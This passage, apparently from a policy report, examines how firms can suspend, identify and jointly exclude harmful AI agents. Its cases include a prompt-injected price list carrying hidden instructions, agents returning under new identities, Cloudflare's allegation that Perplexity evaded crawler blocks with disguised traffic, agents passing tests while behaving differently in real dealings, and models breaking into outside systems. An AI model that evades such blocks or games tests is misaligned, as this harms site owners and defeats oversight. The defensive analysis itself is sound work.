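Firms can agree on rollbacks before they trade. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two users let their agents make a deal on condition that it will be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. A similar term would cover a purchase based on the infected price list. However, sellers would find it harder to predict demand if buyers could often undo their orders. Easy reversals could also make developers and users less careful, because others would bear part of the loss from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance as a remedy, with users paying premiums or a share of each loss. These measures don't help with physical injury or a leaked secret.

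Some people who depend on a blocked agent will have had no part in the harm. If a broker runs one agent for a dozen suppliers, suspending it interrupts business for all of them. The manufacturer could offer them a web form or let staff handle urgent orders while it investigates. It should also tell them about the block directly if it can, because a supplier that leaves its sales to the broker's agent may otherwise learn of the problem only when orders stop arriving.

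For all these tasks, people at the two firms must be able to contact each other while their agents cannot. A telephone call is better than an automatic refusal, because the agent may not report the refusal to its operator. Sharif proposes that each refusal include a reason and state whether the operator can appeal. He argues that an agent's side should be able to find out why it was refused and challenge false information.

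The manufacturer also needs to protect its channel for contacting the supplier. Staff should use a telephone number from the contract, because a number in a recent message could have come from an intruder. They should receive the supplier's emails in a mailbox that none of the manufacturer's agents can read. Otherwise those emails could bring the malicious passage back to the agents.

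## Preventing return under another identity

A restriction binds an operator only if the blocked identity is hard or expensive to replace. Suppose the manufacturer blocks the supplier's agent on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent with a new name and a new signing key asks to trade. If the supplier got the new identity in a few minutes for a dollar, the block has barely affected it. The supplier has lost any trust the old identity had earned, but little of that trust would have remained after the agent sent an infected price list.

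Changing identity is usually hard for an established firm, because its contracts, bank accounts and customers all depend on its name. An anonymous operator with a rented server may have no such ties. Reid and colleagues note that without an identity system, an agent can cheat in one dealing and present itself as a different agent in the next.

### Ways back in

The simplest way for a suspended operator to return is under a new identity, but it can also work through an intermediary. If the supplier asks a broker's agent to place its orders, the manufacturer sees only the broker's valid credential, and the broker may not know about the suspension. The manufacturer can require brokers to state whom they act for and hold them responsible for the orders they pass on. The risk of losing their own access gives brokers a reason to check their clients.

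A fault in the language model can also return without the original operator, because any other company that runs the same model may reintroduce it. The problem is hardest to contain when a developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model under any name.

### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

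The computer scientist John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the classic account of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many members of a network. It examines networks whose members know one another only through messages. A member could try to expose the impostor by giving every identity a demanding computation at the same moment, since one machine would then have to do the work of all the machines it claimed to be. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's power can pass as 50 members. Requiring three members to vouch for each newcomer also fails, because an attacker who controls three can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority certifies identities.

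Reid and colleagues apply the idea to agents' reputations. An agent with four identities can use three of them to report good dealings with the fourth, which then looks like a widely trusted trading partner. They also warn that language models give too much weight to praise when combining reports about an agent, so a genuine complaint may have little effect.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models how the ability to change names affects cooperation. Players from a large population meet at random. Both gain if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating. Players can see the record attached to a partner's current name, and anyone can take a new name. If newcomers were treated as well as players with good records, a cheat could change names after every encounter to escape a bad record. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues"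 by first accepting poor treatment from established players. Honest newcomers must accept this too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium of the model sustains significantly more cooperation than this arrangement.

A small invented example shows how high the price has to be. A new identity costs $1, and one harmful act gains the operator $500. Even if the manufacturer catches every such act and blocks the identity at once, the operator makes $499 each time it returns. Now suppose that every new agent must leave a deposit *D* and forfeits it if it does harm. The operator's profit is:

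*500 − 1 − D*

The profit falls to zero when *D* is $499, so to deter the operator, the manufacturer needs a forfeitable deposit of at least that much or a probation period that costs the operator as much.

If the manufacturer catches each harmful act only with probability *q*, the operator loses its identity and deposit only that often. For a gain *G* and an identity that costs *c*, the expected profit from each act is *G − q(c + D)*, so the deposit has to satisfy:

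*D ≥ G/q − c*

| Gain from one harmful act | Chance of catching it | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | $499 |
| $500 | 50% | $999 |
| $500 | 10% | $4,999 |
| $5 | 100% | $4 |
| $5 | 10% | $49 |

The last two rows suggest a cheaper solution, which is to limit tightly what unknown agents may do. An agent that may only ask for prices can gain very little by misbehaving, so the manufacturer can tolerate identities that are cheap to create. These limits also help against malfunctioning agents and careless operators, who do harm without calculating whether they will gain from it.

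### Identities on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, shows how easy it can be to create identities when nobody checks them. Reid and colleagues cite it as evidence of fabricated identities, because security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts.

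*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers found a key in the Moltbook website's code that gave anyone full access to the site's database. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple program could have created millions more. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as concluding that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

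The 17,000 owners were database accounts, and one person could have held several. Running 88 agents is not in itself deceptive. The figures show that the site did little to prevent Sybil attacks, but they don't show how many owners used extra agents to inflate a reputation or get around a ban.

The database also exposed every agent's login token, so an attacker could have taken over an agent with a good reputation instead of building a reputation from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that weak verification and poor handling of keys made large-scale impersonation possible. Banning a hijacked agent would have punished its owner. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first report on January 31.

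### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity shows how hard it can be to prove that a blocked party has come back. Cloudflare filters traffic for millions of websites and keeps a list of *verified bots*, automated visitors whose operators it has identified. On August 4, 2025, it announced that it had removed Perplexity, an AI company that answers questions using material from the web, from that list.

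Corral, Singhal and colleagues give Cloudflare's account in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Some customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots but said the company was still getting their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks worked against the declared bots. It then set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed. It used robots.txt (a file that states a site's rules for automated visitors) to tell all bots to stay out, and it also blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it described their content in detail.

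Cloudflare reported that after a block on Perplexity's declared bots, requests continued from software that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. When it blocked the disguised traffic too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed access or the site returned a block page, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name.

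Perplexity denied the charge. A spokesman said the bot Cloudflare had identified was not Perplexity's (Dataconomy, 2025). According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, which runs web browsers for AI agents. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. In a statement quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), the company also accused Cloudflare of seeking publicity, hiding its method and refusing to answer questions. Perplexity argued that its assistants fetch pages to answer users' questions. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes its claim that Cloudflare could not tell such assistants from "actual threats".

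Both companies could be partly right. If Perplexity's figure is correct, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic at least 66-fold. But the test sites are better evidence than the traffic estimate, because a mistake about the total would not explain how Perplexity could describe websites that nobody else knew about. The tests show that Perplexity obtained the content, but not whether it used its own software or an intermediary's. BrowserBase's records could help settle that. Perplexity's argument about assistants is about whether sites should let them in, and does not explain why a blocked visitor would return disguised as an ordinary browser.

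When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, Perplexity lost the default access that sites gave those bots at the time. Removal could not stop disguised requests that never used Perplexity's name, so Cloudflare also added rules to detect them.

Cloudflare has since changed what verification means. In July 2026, its *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for all customers over bots that search, act as agents or collect training data. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) explains that verification now confirms only a bot's identity, while each site's policy determines whether the bot gets in. Verified bots that ignore a site's stated preferences about the use of its content may lose their status. In August, Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a way for operators to submit, edit and track applications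 to its directory. In October, its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuing checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. These checks would catch a verified bot that misbehaves under its own name but would miss disguised traffic unless Cloudflare could link it to the bot.

Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists both of Perplexity's declared bots in a selection of crawlers from major AI companies, but the listing does not show that Cloudflare has verified them again.

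### Verified principals and proof of personhood

If every agent's credential names a verified principal, a platform can keep blocking the same operator when they switch agents. On Moltbook, an owner with 88 agents would have counted as one party. A platform can also restrict the principal directly. Pattison and colleagues report that an executive at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access through agents like OpenClaw. Such a threat may deter people with established accounts, because they have something to lose even if their agents do not.

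Verification makes return more expensive, but an operator could still set up a new company. In the earlier example, if registering a company costs $200 instead of $1, the required deposit falls from $499 to $300. The issuer should also check who owns and runs the company. Otherwise the same people can return whenever the expected gain exceeds the registration fee.

*Proof of personhood* goes further by allowing each person only one root credential, from which all of their agents' credentials derive. Reid and colleagues compare it to existing checks based on state documents, telephone numbers or credit cards, and note that these are not easy to scale. People without the right documents would be shut out. Someone could also sell or lend a credential to a banned operator.

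The main objection is loss of privacy. A buyer may not want every shop to know who sent its agent, and a central register of people and their agents would be valuable to thieves and governments. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed having an intermediary check that a person has not yet received a pseudonym for a particular marketplace, then certify one without seeing it. The marketplace can permanently ban the pseudonym without learning whose it is, and the person cannot get another for that marketplace. However, the ban would not carry over to other marketplaces, where the person has different pseudonyms. A wrongly banned person could not start again under a new pseudonym, so the marketplace would need a reliable appeals process.

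Verification could also exclude small operators and people who run agents on their own machines. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. They cite as a precedent Let's Encrypt, a service that made secure web connections almost universal by issuing free certificates automatically. A similar service for agents would make them easier to recognise, but free credentials would also make it easier to return under a new identity unless the issuer limited how many each principal could get. The manufacturer can avoid excluding these operators by letting them choose between verifying a principal, paying a deposit and accepting very low exposure limits.

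### Deposits and probation

A deposit can work even if the manufacturer doesn't know who the operator is, because the operator still stands to lose the money. The operator could pay the deposit anonymously, since people can create cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

For an honest newcomer, a deposit is usually much cheaper than probation. If the manufacturer returns the $499 after six months, the newcomer loses only the use of the money, worth about $20 at 8% annual interest. If low order limits instead reduce its profit by $20 a week, 25 weeks of probation cost it $500.

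Probation may also fail to deter an attacker. A supplier that wants to return to normal trade loses the same $500, but an attacker with no goods to sell loses nothing from low order limits and only has to wait, which it can do with a hundred identities at once. The manufacturer should therefore end probation after a set number of completed transactions rather than weeks. If each honest transaction costs an attacker $10, requiring 50 makes a new identity cost $500. That is still too little if the next tier allows a theft of $50,000, so deposits should rise with exposure limits.

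Friedman and Resnick warned that entry fees exclude players who expect to gain little, and deposits can also exclude firms short of cash. An operator with 100 agents would have to tie up $49,900 if each needed its own deposit. A single deposit for the whole group costs less, but it must cover what all the agents could gain together, and the manufacturer must know that they belong to the same operator.

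If the manufacturer both decides when an operator forfeits its deposit and keeps the money, it can profit from a false accusation. An independent party should hold the deposit, and forfeited money should go to whoever suffered the harm, up to the amount of their loss.

### Recognising a returning agent by its behaviour

An agent that returns under a new name may still be recognizable by its behavior. Online marketplaces already look for fake accounts by comparing account details and patterns of activity, and Reid and colleagues suggest using similar statistical methods to find groups of agents with a single owner. These methods don't need the operator's cooperation, so they can help where identity checks fail.

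False matches are a serious problem because returning agents are likely to be rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, of which 20 belong to banned operators. A detector that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 agents correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only about 15% of its matches would be correct. That share could be lower in practice, because agents built on the same model and software may behave alike, and agents that use the same browser service may share its network addresses. Perplexity's complaint about BrowserBase concerned this kind of false match.

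A match is therefore a good reason to ask for a credential or a deposit, but a poor reason for a ban. The operator also needs to know enough about the evidence to challenge it. Disclosing that evidence conflicts with keeping the method effective, since Corral and colleagues expected the disguised traffic to change as soon as they published their findings. An independent reviewer could examine the full evidence in confidence while the operator receives a summary.

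### Banning a model version

A ban on a model version is harder to enforce than a ban on an operator. An operator usually has a legal identity, a bank account and customers, and the manufacturer can refuse to contract with it. But many operators can run the same model version, and the manufacturer sees only the messages their agents send. If Hugging Face had tried to ban GPT-5.6 after the July attack, it would have had to recognise the model inside thousands of agents with different names, tools and instructions.

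If the developer hosts the model and agrees to enforce the ban, it can withdraw that version from everyone. No one can withdraw a version once its weights are public. An operator can also adjust the weights slightly, which changes the model's digital fingerprint but may leave the fault intact. The manufacturer then has to decide whether the altered model is still the banned version.

Operators may also misstate which model they use. Allen and colleagues observe that organisations have claimed to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer's chip, can produce a signed certificate that a particular program generated a particular output. This is much stronger evidence than the operator's word, but it is available only from operators who have suitable hardware and choose to use it. Even then, an approved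 program could forward questions to the banned model and return its answers, so the certificate would have to cover every outside service that contributed to the output.

The manufacturer could instead test agents for the fault itself, whatever model they run. For example, it could give each new agent a harmless document containing a hidden instruction and check whether the agent follows it. This would also catch altered copies and other models with the same weakness. However, Reid and colleagues warn that such tests can show that a dangerous capability exists but cannot rule it out, because an agent may behave well in a test and differently in real dealings. If an unknown agent passes, the manufacturer therefore has reason to raise its limits gradually. It also has reason to restrict any agent that fails, even if the operator has never caused trouble.

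## Acting together with other firms

If only the manufacturer suspends the supplier's agent, the supplier loses just one customer. The agent can keep sending infected price lists to other buyers, whose agents may pass the infected text back to the manufacturer. If those buyers also suspend the agent, the text can no longer spread this way, and the supplier loses far more by leaving the fault unrepaired. Warning other buyers can also protect those the agent has not yet reached.

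Joint action is hard to arrange because the firms that take part bear the burden, while every firm that deals with the agent benefits from its repair.

### Why each platform gains by staying out

Suppose ten platforms each bring a developer $1 million a month. The developer's agents have a fault that harms all ten, and the repair would cost $4 million. Some of the platforms announce that they will suspend the agents for a month unless the developer makes the repair. If *k* platforms take part, the developer stands to lose *k* million dollars, so it has a reason to pay for the repair only when:

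*k > 4*

Five platforms are therefore enough. The threat works because the developer can avoid the loss by spending $4 million. If the suspension lasted a month either way, the developer would have no reason to spend the $4 million.

Now suppose the repair is worth $600,000 to each platform. To join, a platform must spend $200,000 on preparations, such as finding other agents for its customers, because the developer won't believe a threat the platform couldn't carry out.

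| Other platforms that join | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −$200,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 5 to 9 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

A platform gains by joining only if exactly four others do, and platforms that decide separately cannot know this. If the other nine are all equally likely to join, the chance that exactly four do so is highest when each joins with probability 4/9:

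*126 × (4/9)⁴ × (5/9)⁵ ≈ 26%*

Joining costs $200,000 and makes a $600,000 difference only in that case, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that case exceeds one in three. The chance is never that high, so the platforms do nothing even though all ten want the repair.

Conditional pledges solve part of the problem. Each platform promises to take part if at least four others do, and starts preparing only after the fifth has signed, so no platform pays for a threat that fails. Each platform still hopes that five others will sign first, but a deadline limits the waiting, because a platform that sees four signatures on the last day gains $400,000 by adding its own. Competition law may restrict such pledges between rivals.

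A smaller group could threaten a longer suspension. If preparation costs rise in proportion to the suspension's length, two platforms that threaten two and a half months would each spend $500,000 and still come out $100,000 ahead. One platform acting alone would have to threaten more than four months and spend over $800,000, which is more than the repair is worth to it.

### Community enforcement

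In a long relationship between two firms, each has a reason to behave well because the other can retaliate later. When firms keep changing partners, a firm that is cheated may never deal with the cheater again, so other firms have to retaliate on its behalf. Economists call this *community enforcement*. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that such enforcement can sustain cooperation among self-interested players, in one example even when each player knows only its own experience.

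With so little information, enforcement works by contagion. A player who meets a cheat starts to cheat everyone, the new victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the player who began it. The threat of this collapse deters the first act of cheating. But a collapse hurts honest players as much as the culprit, as if the manufacturer responded to one infected price list by breaking its agreements with every supplier.

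Better information allows the group to punish only the cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can accurately observe one another, while large groups with limited information can rely on contagion instead. The leading AI developers are a small group, but agent operators are numerous and often anonymous. Exclusion should therefore be easier to organise against a developer than against an unknown operator, provided the other developers learn what happened.

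Contagion can tolerate some error, even though a single misunderstanding could set it off. In Ellison's (1994) model, from *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, players cannot recognise their opponents, yet cooperation survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. Later theoretical work found a more serious weakness, which is that contagion fails if even a small fraction of players stick to fixed behaviour regardless of how it affects them. A faulty agent whose operator ignores complaints is a player of this kind, and a group that faces many such agents has to identify and exclude them individually.

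### Forms of joint action

Firms can cooperate without deciding everything together. The table runs from sharing facts to making a common decision.

| Form | Who decides | Who can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Each recipient decides how to respond | The reporting firm, especially about the cause or the culprit |
| Shared blocklist | The list's keeper chooses the entries, and each subscriber chooses whether to apply them | The keeper, and with it every subscriber that applies entries automatically |
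| Common directory that delists agents | The directory's owner | The owner, or the parties whose ratings it relies on |
| Agreed response plan | The members in advance, and a coordinator on the day | The members, if they failed to foresee the incident, or a coordinator who starts the plan needlessly |
| Joint suspension | The members, by a vote or an agreed rule | The whole group at once |

Firms can most easily start by sharing incident reports. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations tend to discover incidents internally and not share them. They recommend that firms in a shared environment make reporting compulsory, because a failure that spreads between companies may be noticed by only one of them. In open environments, they suggest that firms voluntarily share the patterns they observe. The manufacturer could send other buyers the exact passage from the price list, with the time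 it arrived and the instructions it contained for agents. The buyers could then search their own systems for the passage, and the report would be useful even if the manufacturer were wrong about who wrote it.

An independent body can also establish the facts, so that other firms don't have to rely on either the victim or the developer. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on September 21, 2026, about the conduct of OpenAI's agents between May and July. This was two months after OpenAI acknowledged its role, too late to guide an emergency block.

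The operator is often the first to know that its agent has done harm, and it has a reason to keep quiet. Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, so they offer leniency to the first member that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel. They propose a similar scheme for AI agents that collude, with smaller rewards for later reports. A group of platforms could promise a shorter suspension to an operator that promptly reports its own agent. The incentive would be weaker, because a cartel member fears that another member will confess first, while an operator may be the only party that knows about the harm.

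A shared directory can show an agent's record as well as its address. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is building a registry, run by many institutions, that reports each agent's accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that because these signals come from agents' reports about one another, agents could inflate or poison them, and no operator would be responsible for the resulting score.

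A response plan saves time by settling roles beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend one for data leaks in a shared environment. For the infected price list, the plan might list a contact at each firm, specify who may pause messages and set a time for reviewing the pause. On the open internet, no single operator can stop an attack that spreads through shared tools and registries. Other fields already have the components of a joint response, such as stock-market circuit breakers and teams that coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. But Reid and colleagues find that agent operators have no forum for acting jointly and no legal protection for doing so.

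### Proposals for joint refusal among AI developers

As of October 2026, no public agreement or widely known proposal appears to exist under which AI developers would refuse to deal with the agents of a developer whose deployment caused harm. The commitments developers made after the July attack concern their own conduct. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, the first step that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed. On September 14, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The same day, a European expert council that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for resilience to AI crises, which is a task for governments as much as for companies.

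In the closest scheme, Idowu and colleagues at Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia and the company Sahel AI propose that platforms exclude colluding agents in three degrees. Soft exclusion lets an agent keep operating, but only with limited partners and under closer scrutiny. Hard exclusion removes it for a fixed time or number of interactions, and permanent debarment is for severe or repeated violations. The scheme is modeled on public procurement, where the World Bank barred the firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud. Several platforms could adopt the same steps together, but the scheme penalizes agents on a platform and does not commit developers to refuse to deal with a rival.

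*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) goes further towards a collective penalty. Agents would operate as identifiable business entities on a shared blockchain, with money at stake. If an agent broke the rules, enforcement bodies would examine its signed records and impose sanctions. A change to the rules would then apply across the network, and finally the agent would lose part of its stake and its payments would stop. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has an interest in the scheme's adoption because the scheme would use its blockchain and token. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its case study illustrates a design rather than a running system. No leading AI developer visibly backs either scheme.

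Developers have a reason to hesitate over a strict pact. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so such a pact would have penalised several of its likely members within months. That risk may tempt developers to write a weak rule, but it could also encourage them to write a fair one, since none of them knows whether it will next be the accuser or the accused. They would also have to decide whose agents the pact covers. Anthropic could stop its own agents from dealing with OpenAI's, but customers run many of the agents built on Claude and may not want to join a boycott.

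### Email blocklists and the McColo disconnection

Email providers have used shared blocklists for decades. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, compiles and publishes lists of internet addresses. Each email provider decides whether its mail servers will refuse messages from the addresses on a list.

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined seven weeks of email to a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider ran several quick checks, including a Spamhaus blocklist for some customers, and analysed the content only of messages that passed. In the first five weeks, the quick checks removed between 32% and 56% of the spam. These figures combine the blocklist's effect with that of the other checks, and Clayton did not measure how much genuine mail the blocklist rejected.

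Agents are harder to blocklist than spammers. A computer that sends thousands of similar messages is easy to recognise, but an agent may do harm only once, in a message that looks ordinary, from an address shared with other customers of a cloud company. Mistakes can also do more harm. Someone can resend a rejected email, but rejecting an agent may leave a purchase half finished.

A much stronger joint measure came in the same seven weeks. McColo, a Californian hosting company, hosted the control servers of several *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Complaints had not worked. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had investigated McColo for the Washington Post, took his evidence to the two companies that connected it to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both cut off service, and McColo went offline on November 11, 2008. According to Virus Bulletin's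 *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), the control servers it hosted had been responsible for more than 75% of the spam sent worldwide each day.

Spam fell almost at once. Spamhaus recorded about 60% fewer delivery attempts, though other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. The lowest figures may have come from providers that counted only the spam that got past blocklists. Clayton's data fit this explanation, because mail from blocklisted addresses fell by more than the total.

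Within days of the cut-off, on the weekend of November 15, McColo reconnected through another network company, Telia, and the botnets started sending spam again. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, which restored the cut-off, but one company outside the original pair had been enough to undo it.

The botnets recovered anyway. *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008) reported that the security company MessageLabs saw spam double in a week in late November. By December, estimates ranged from less than half of the old level to about two-thirds. Spam had fully recovered by the first week of February according to the German email company eleven (2009), or by the second half of March according to Google's figures, reported in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The effect therefore lasted about three to four and a half months. If spam fell by 60%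 and then rose steadily to its old level, the average reduction over that time was 30%, equivalent to about 27 to 40 days' worth of spam.

Spammers returned and adapted. New botnets had replaced the lost ones, according to eleven, and eWeek quotes Google's security team as saying that spammers seemed to be adopting strategies to avoid another disconnection like McColo's. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it, but total volume still recovered.

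The McColo case is a poor guide to restricting an AI developer. Only two companies had to act, so they never faced the problem of the ten platforms. A developer that hosts its own models also depends on a few network and cloud companies, but if they cut it off, they would also stop the agents of all its innocent customers. Nobody can cut off a model this way once its weights are public. The botnet operators were also criminals whom nobody expected to reform, whereas a developer can repair its agents. The botnets needed months to recover, while OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming tests on its rebuilt package service.

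### Servers that cut ties in the Fediverse

Evidence on the harms of blocking comes from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers whose users can exchange messages. An administrator can *defederate* from another server, which blocks all communication between the two. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) studied 214 such blocks. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had previously replied to someone on the other server. They compared each account with a similar one unaffected by any block, over the 91 days before and after the block.

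On the blocked servers, a typical affected account's posts fell about 21%, from 24.9 a week just before the block to 19.6 just after it. The matching account made 22.8. On the blocking servers, Colglazier and colleagues found no measurable change and concluded that a server can block another without losing activity. If so, firms would have less reason to stay out of a joint suspension. But the study's regression estimate for the blocking servers is a fall of about 8%, with a 95% credible interval from a 22% fall to a 7% rise, so the data cannot rule out a loss as large as the one on the blocked servers.

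The blocks did not measurably change the toxicity of posts, as scored by software that rates rude or disrespectful language. Colglazier and colleagues point out that users of a blocked server may never learn that it was blocked, or why. A penalty is unlikely to improve anyone's conduct under those conditions, which is a reason to tell an operator exactly what it must fix.

The study provides little evidence about many servers acting against one. Colglazier and colleagues excluded accounts that experienced blocks on more than one day and blocks that disappeared from the public record within 92 days, so the study does not cover a series of blocks by different servers or a one-month suspension. The comparison with agents also fails on motive, because people may post less when they lose an audience, while an agent keeps following its instructions until its operator changes them.

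### How errors spread between firms

A mistake by one firm becomes much more harmful when the others copy it. Suppose that in any month, each of the ten platforms has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an innocent operator. If a single report triggers a joint suspension, the chance of a wrongful one is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%*

If the group waits for reports from two platforms, the chance falls to:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%*

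The group gives up little in return if the fault is widespread. If each platform has an even chance of noticing a real fault, at least two of the ten will notice it about 99% of the time. But a fault that affects only one platform will never produce a second report, so the affected platform still needs to be free to act alone.

The calculation assumes that the platforms make their mistakes independently. If five platforms report an operator because it appears on the same blocklist, the group has only one piece of evidence. Each entry should therefore name the firm that observed the conduct directly, describe what that firm saw, and expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Members can then count the firms that observed the conduct instead of the lists that include the operator.

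Idowu and colleagues raise further problems with shared penalties for agents that act together. Coordinated conduct can be very hard to trace to one agent, and a penalty may fall on an organisation for behaviour it never programmed. They also warn that overly broad sanctions may lead agents to give up useful cooperation. In an emergency, a group of firms can largely avoid these problems by sharing the harmful message or stolen credential first and leaving penalties until it knows more.

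### Innocent users and firms that stay out

Joint exclusion harms innocent users more than a series of separate blocks, because it takes away their alternatives. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a developer's agents on one of ten platforms. If that platform suspends the agents, each business can move to another for $50, or $50,000 in total. If all ten suspend them, each business loses $2,000 in missed sales, or $2 million in total.

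The threat only needs five of the ten platforms to work, so a sixth would add unnecessary harm. A group can stop recruiting once it has enough members, so that users can still turn to the remaining platforms. If the danger is so great that every platform has to act, they can still allow limited access, such as orders that a person enters by hand. They can also exempt operators whose agents use the same model but pass a test for the fault.

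A group short of members may pressure firms that stay out. Five platforms could threaten to stop trading with the other five unless they join, and joining would be worthwhile for any platform that would otherwise lose more than $200,000. This would overcome free-riding, but it would also force a platform that honestly doubts the evidence to join. That platform might be right, and its refusal could be the only sign that the others had copied an error.

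A group can put pressure on other firms without threatening them. Reid and colleagues advise companies to let their agents deal only through infrastructure the companies trust. If a group's members all trust the same directory, a small firm not listed in it may lose their business even though nobody has accused it of anything. The group can reduce this danger by restricting outsiders only for their own conduct. Members have good reason to refuse orders that a broker knowingly passes on for a suspended agent, because the broker is helping the agent return, but a broker that merely continues its own trade with the agent does them no direct harm.

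### Who keeps the list

Whoever maintains a widely used blocklist can shut a firm out of a market without owning any of its platforms. The maintainer could favour its customers, give in to a government or punish a critic, and subscribers that apply entries automatically might not notice. A large platform that maintained the list would be even more tempted to misuse it, because it could exclude its competitors.

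Ruan's answer is to divide the power, with separate bodies to make the rules, carry out the work and judge the results, so that no agent can approve its own conduct. These bodies would all still depend on the same blockchain. Ruan also acknowledges that more theoretical work is needed on when participants would accept the decisions as legitimate.

Email providers have a simpler safeguard, because they can stop using a list they distrust. This puts some pressure on whoever keeps the list, if other lists exist and switching is easy. Platforms that share a list of agents could also require its keeper to publish its criteria, give reasons to the operators it lists and submit disputed entries to someone who does not work for it. Each platform should be able to override an entry after looking at the evidence. A platform could abuse this right to keep the developer's business while others take the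 losses from a suspension, so the other members could ask it to explain each override.

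## What the law allows

Businesses in the United States and the European Union are generally free to choose whom they deal with, so a company can usually block the agent of an operator it has no relationship with, without giving a reason. If the agent keeps coming back, the company may need a court order to stop the operator. The operator may also sue over the block if it breached a contract, if several rivals agreed on it, or if the company that imposed it dominates a market.

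### The power to refuse

US website owners have mainly used contract, computer-access statutes and trespass against unwanted automated visitors, as Pattison and colleagues explain.

A website's terms of service can forbid automated access, and a user who accepts them and then sends an agent breaks the agreement. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a data company copied information from public LinkedIn profiles. This probably did not violate hacking law, but a federal court ruled in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. But terms bind only those who have accepted them, and only for the conduct they cover. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court found that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out.

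If an agent clicks "I agree", its user has probably accepted the terms. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform act under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that a website owner could use contract terms to restrict copying of a database that was not protected by copyright or a similar right.

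The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and in doing so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorisation only when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them. Misusing information they are allowed to access does not count.

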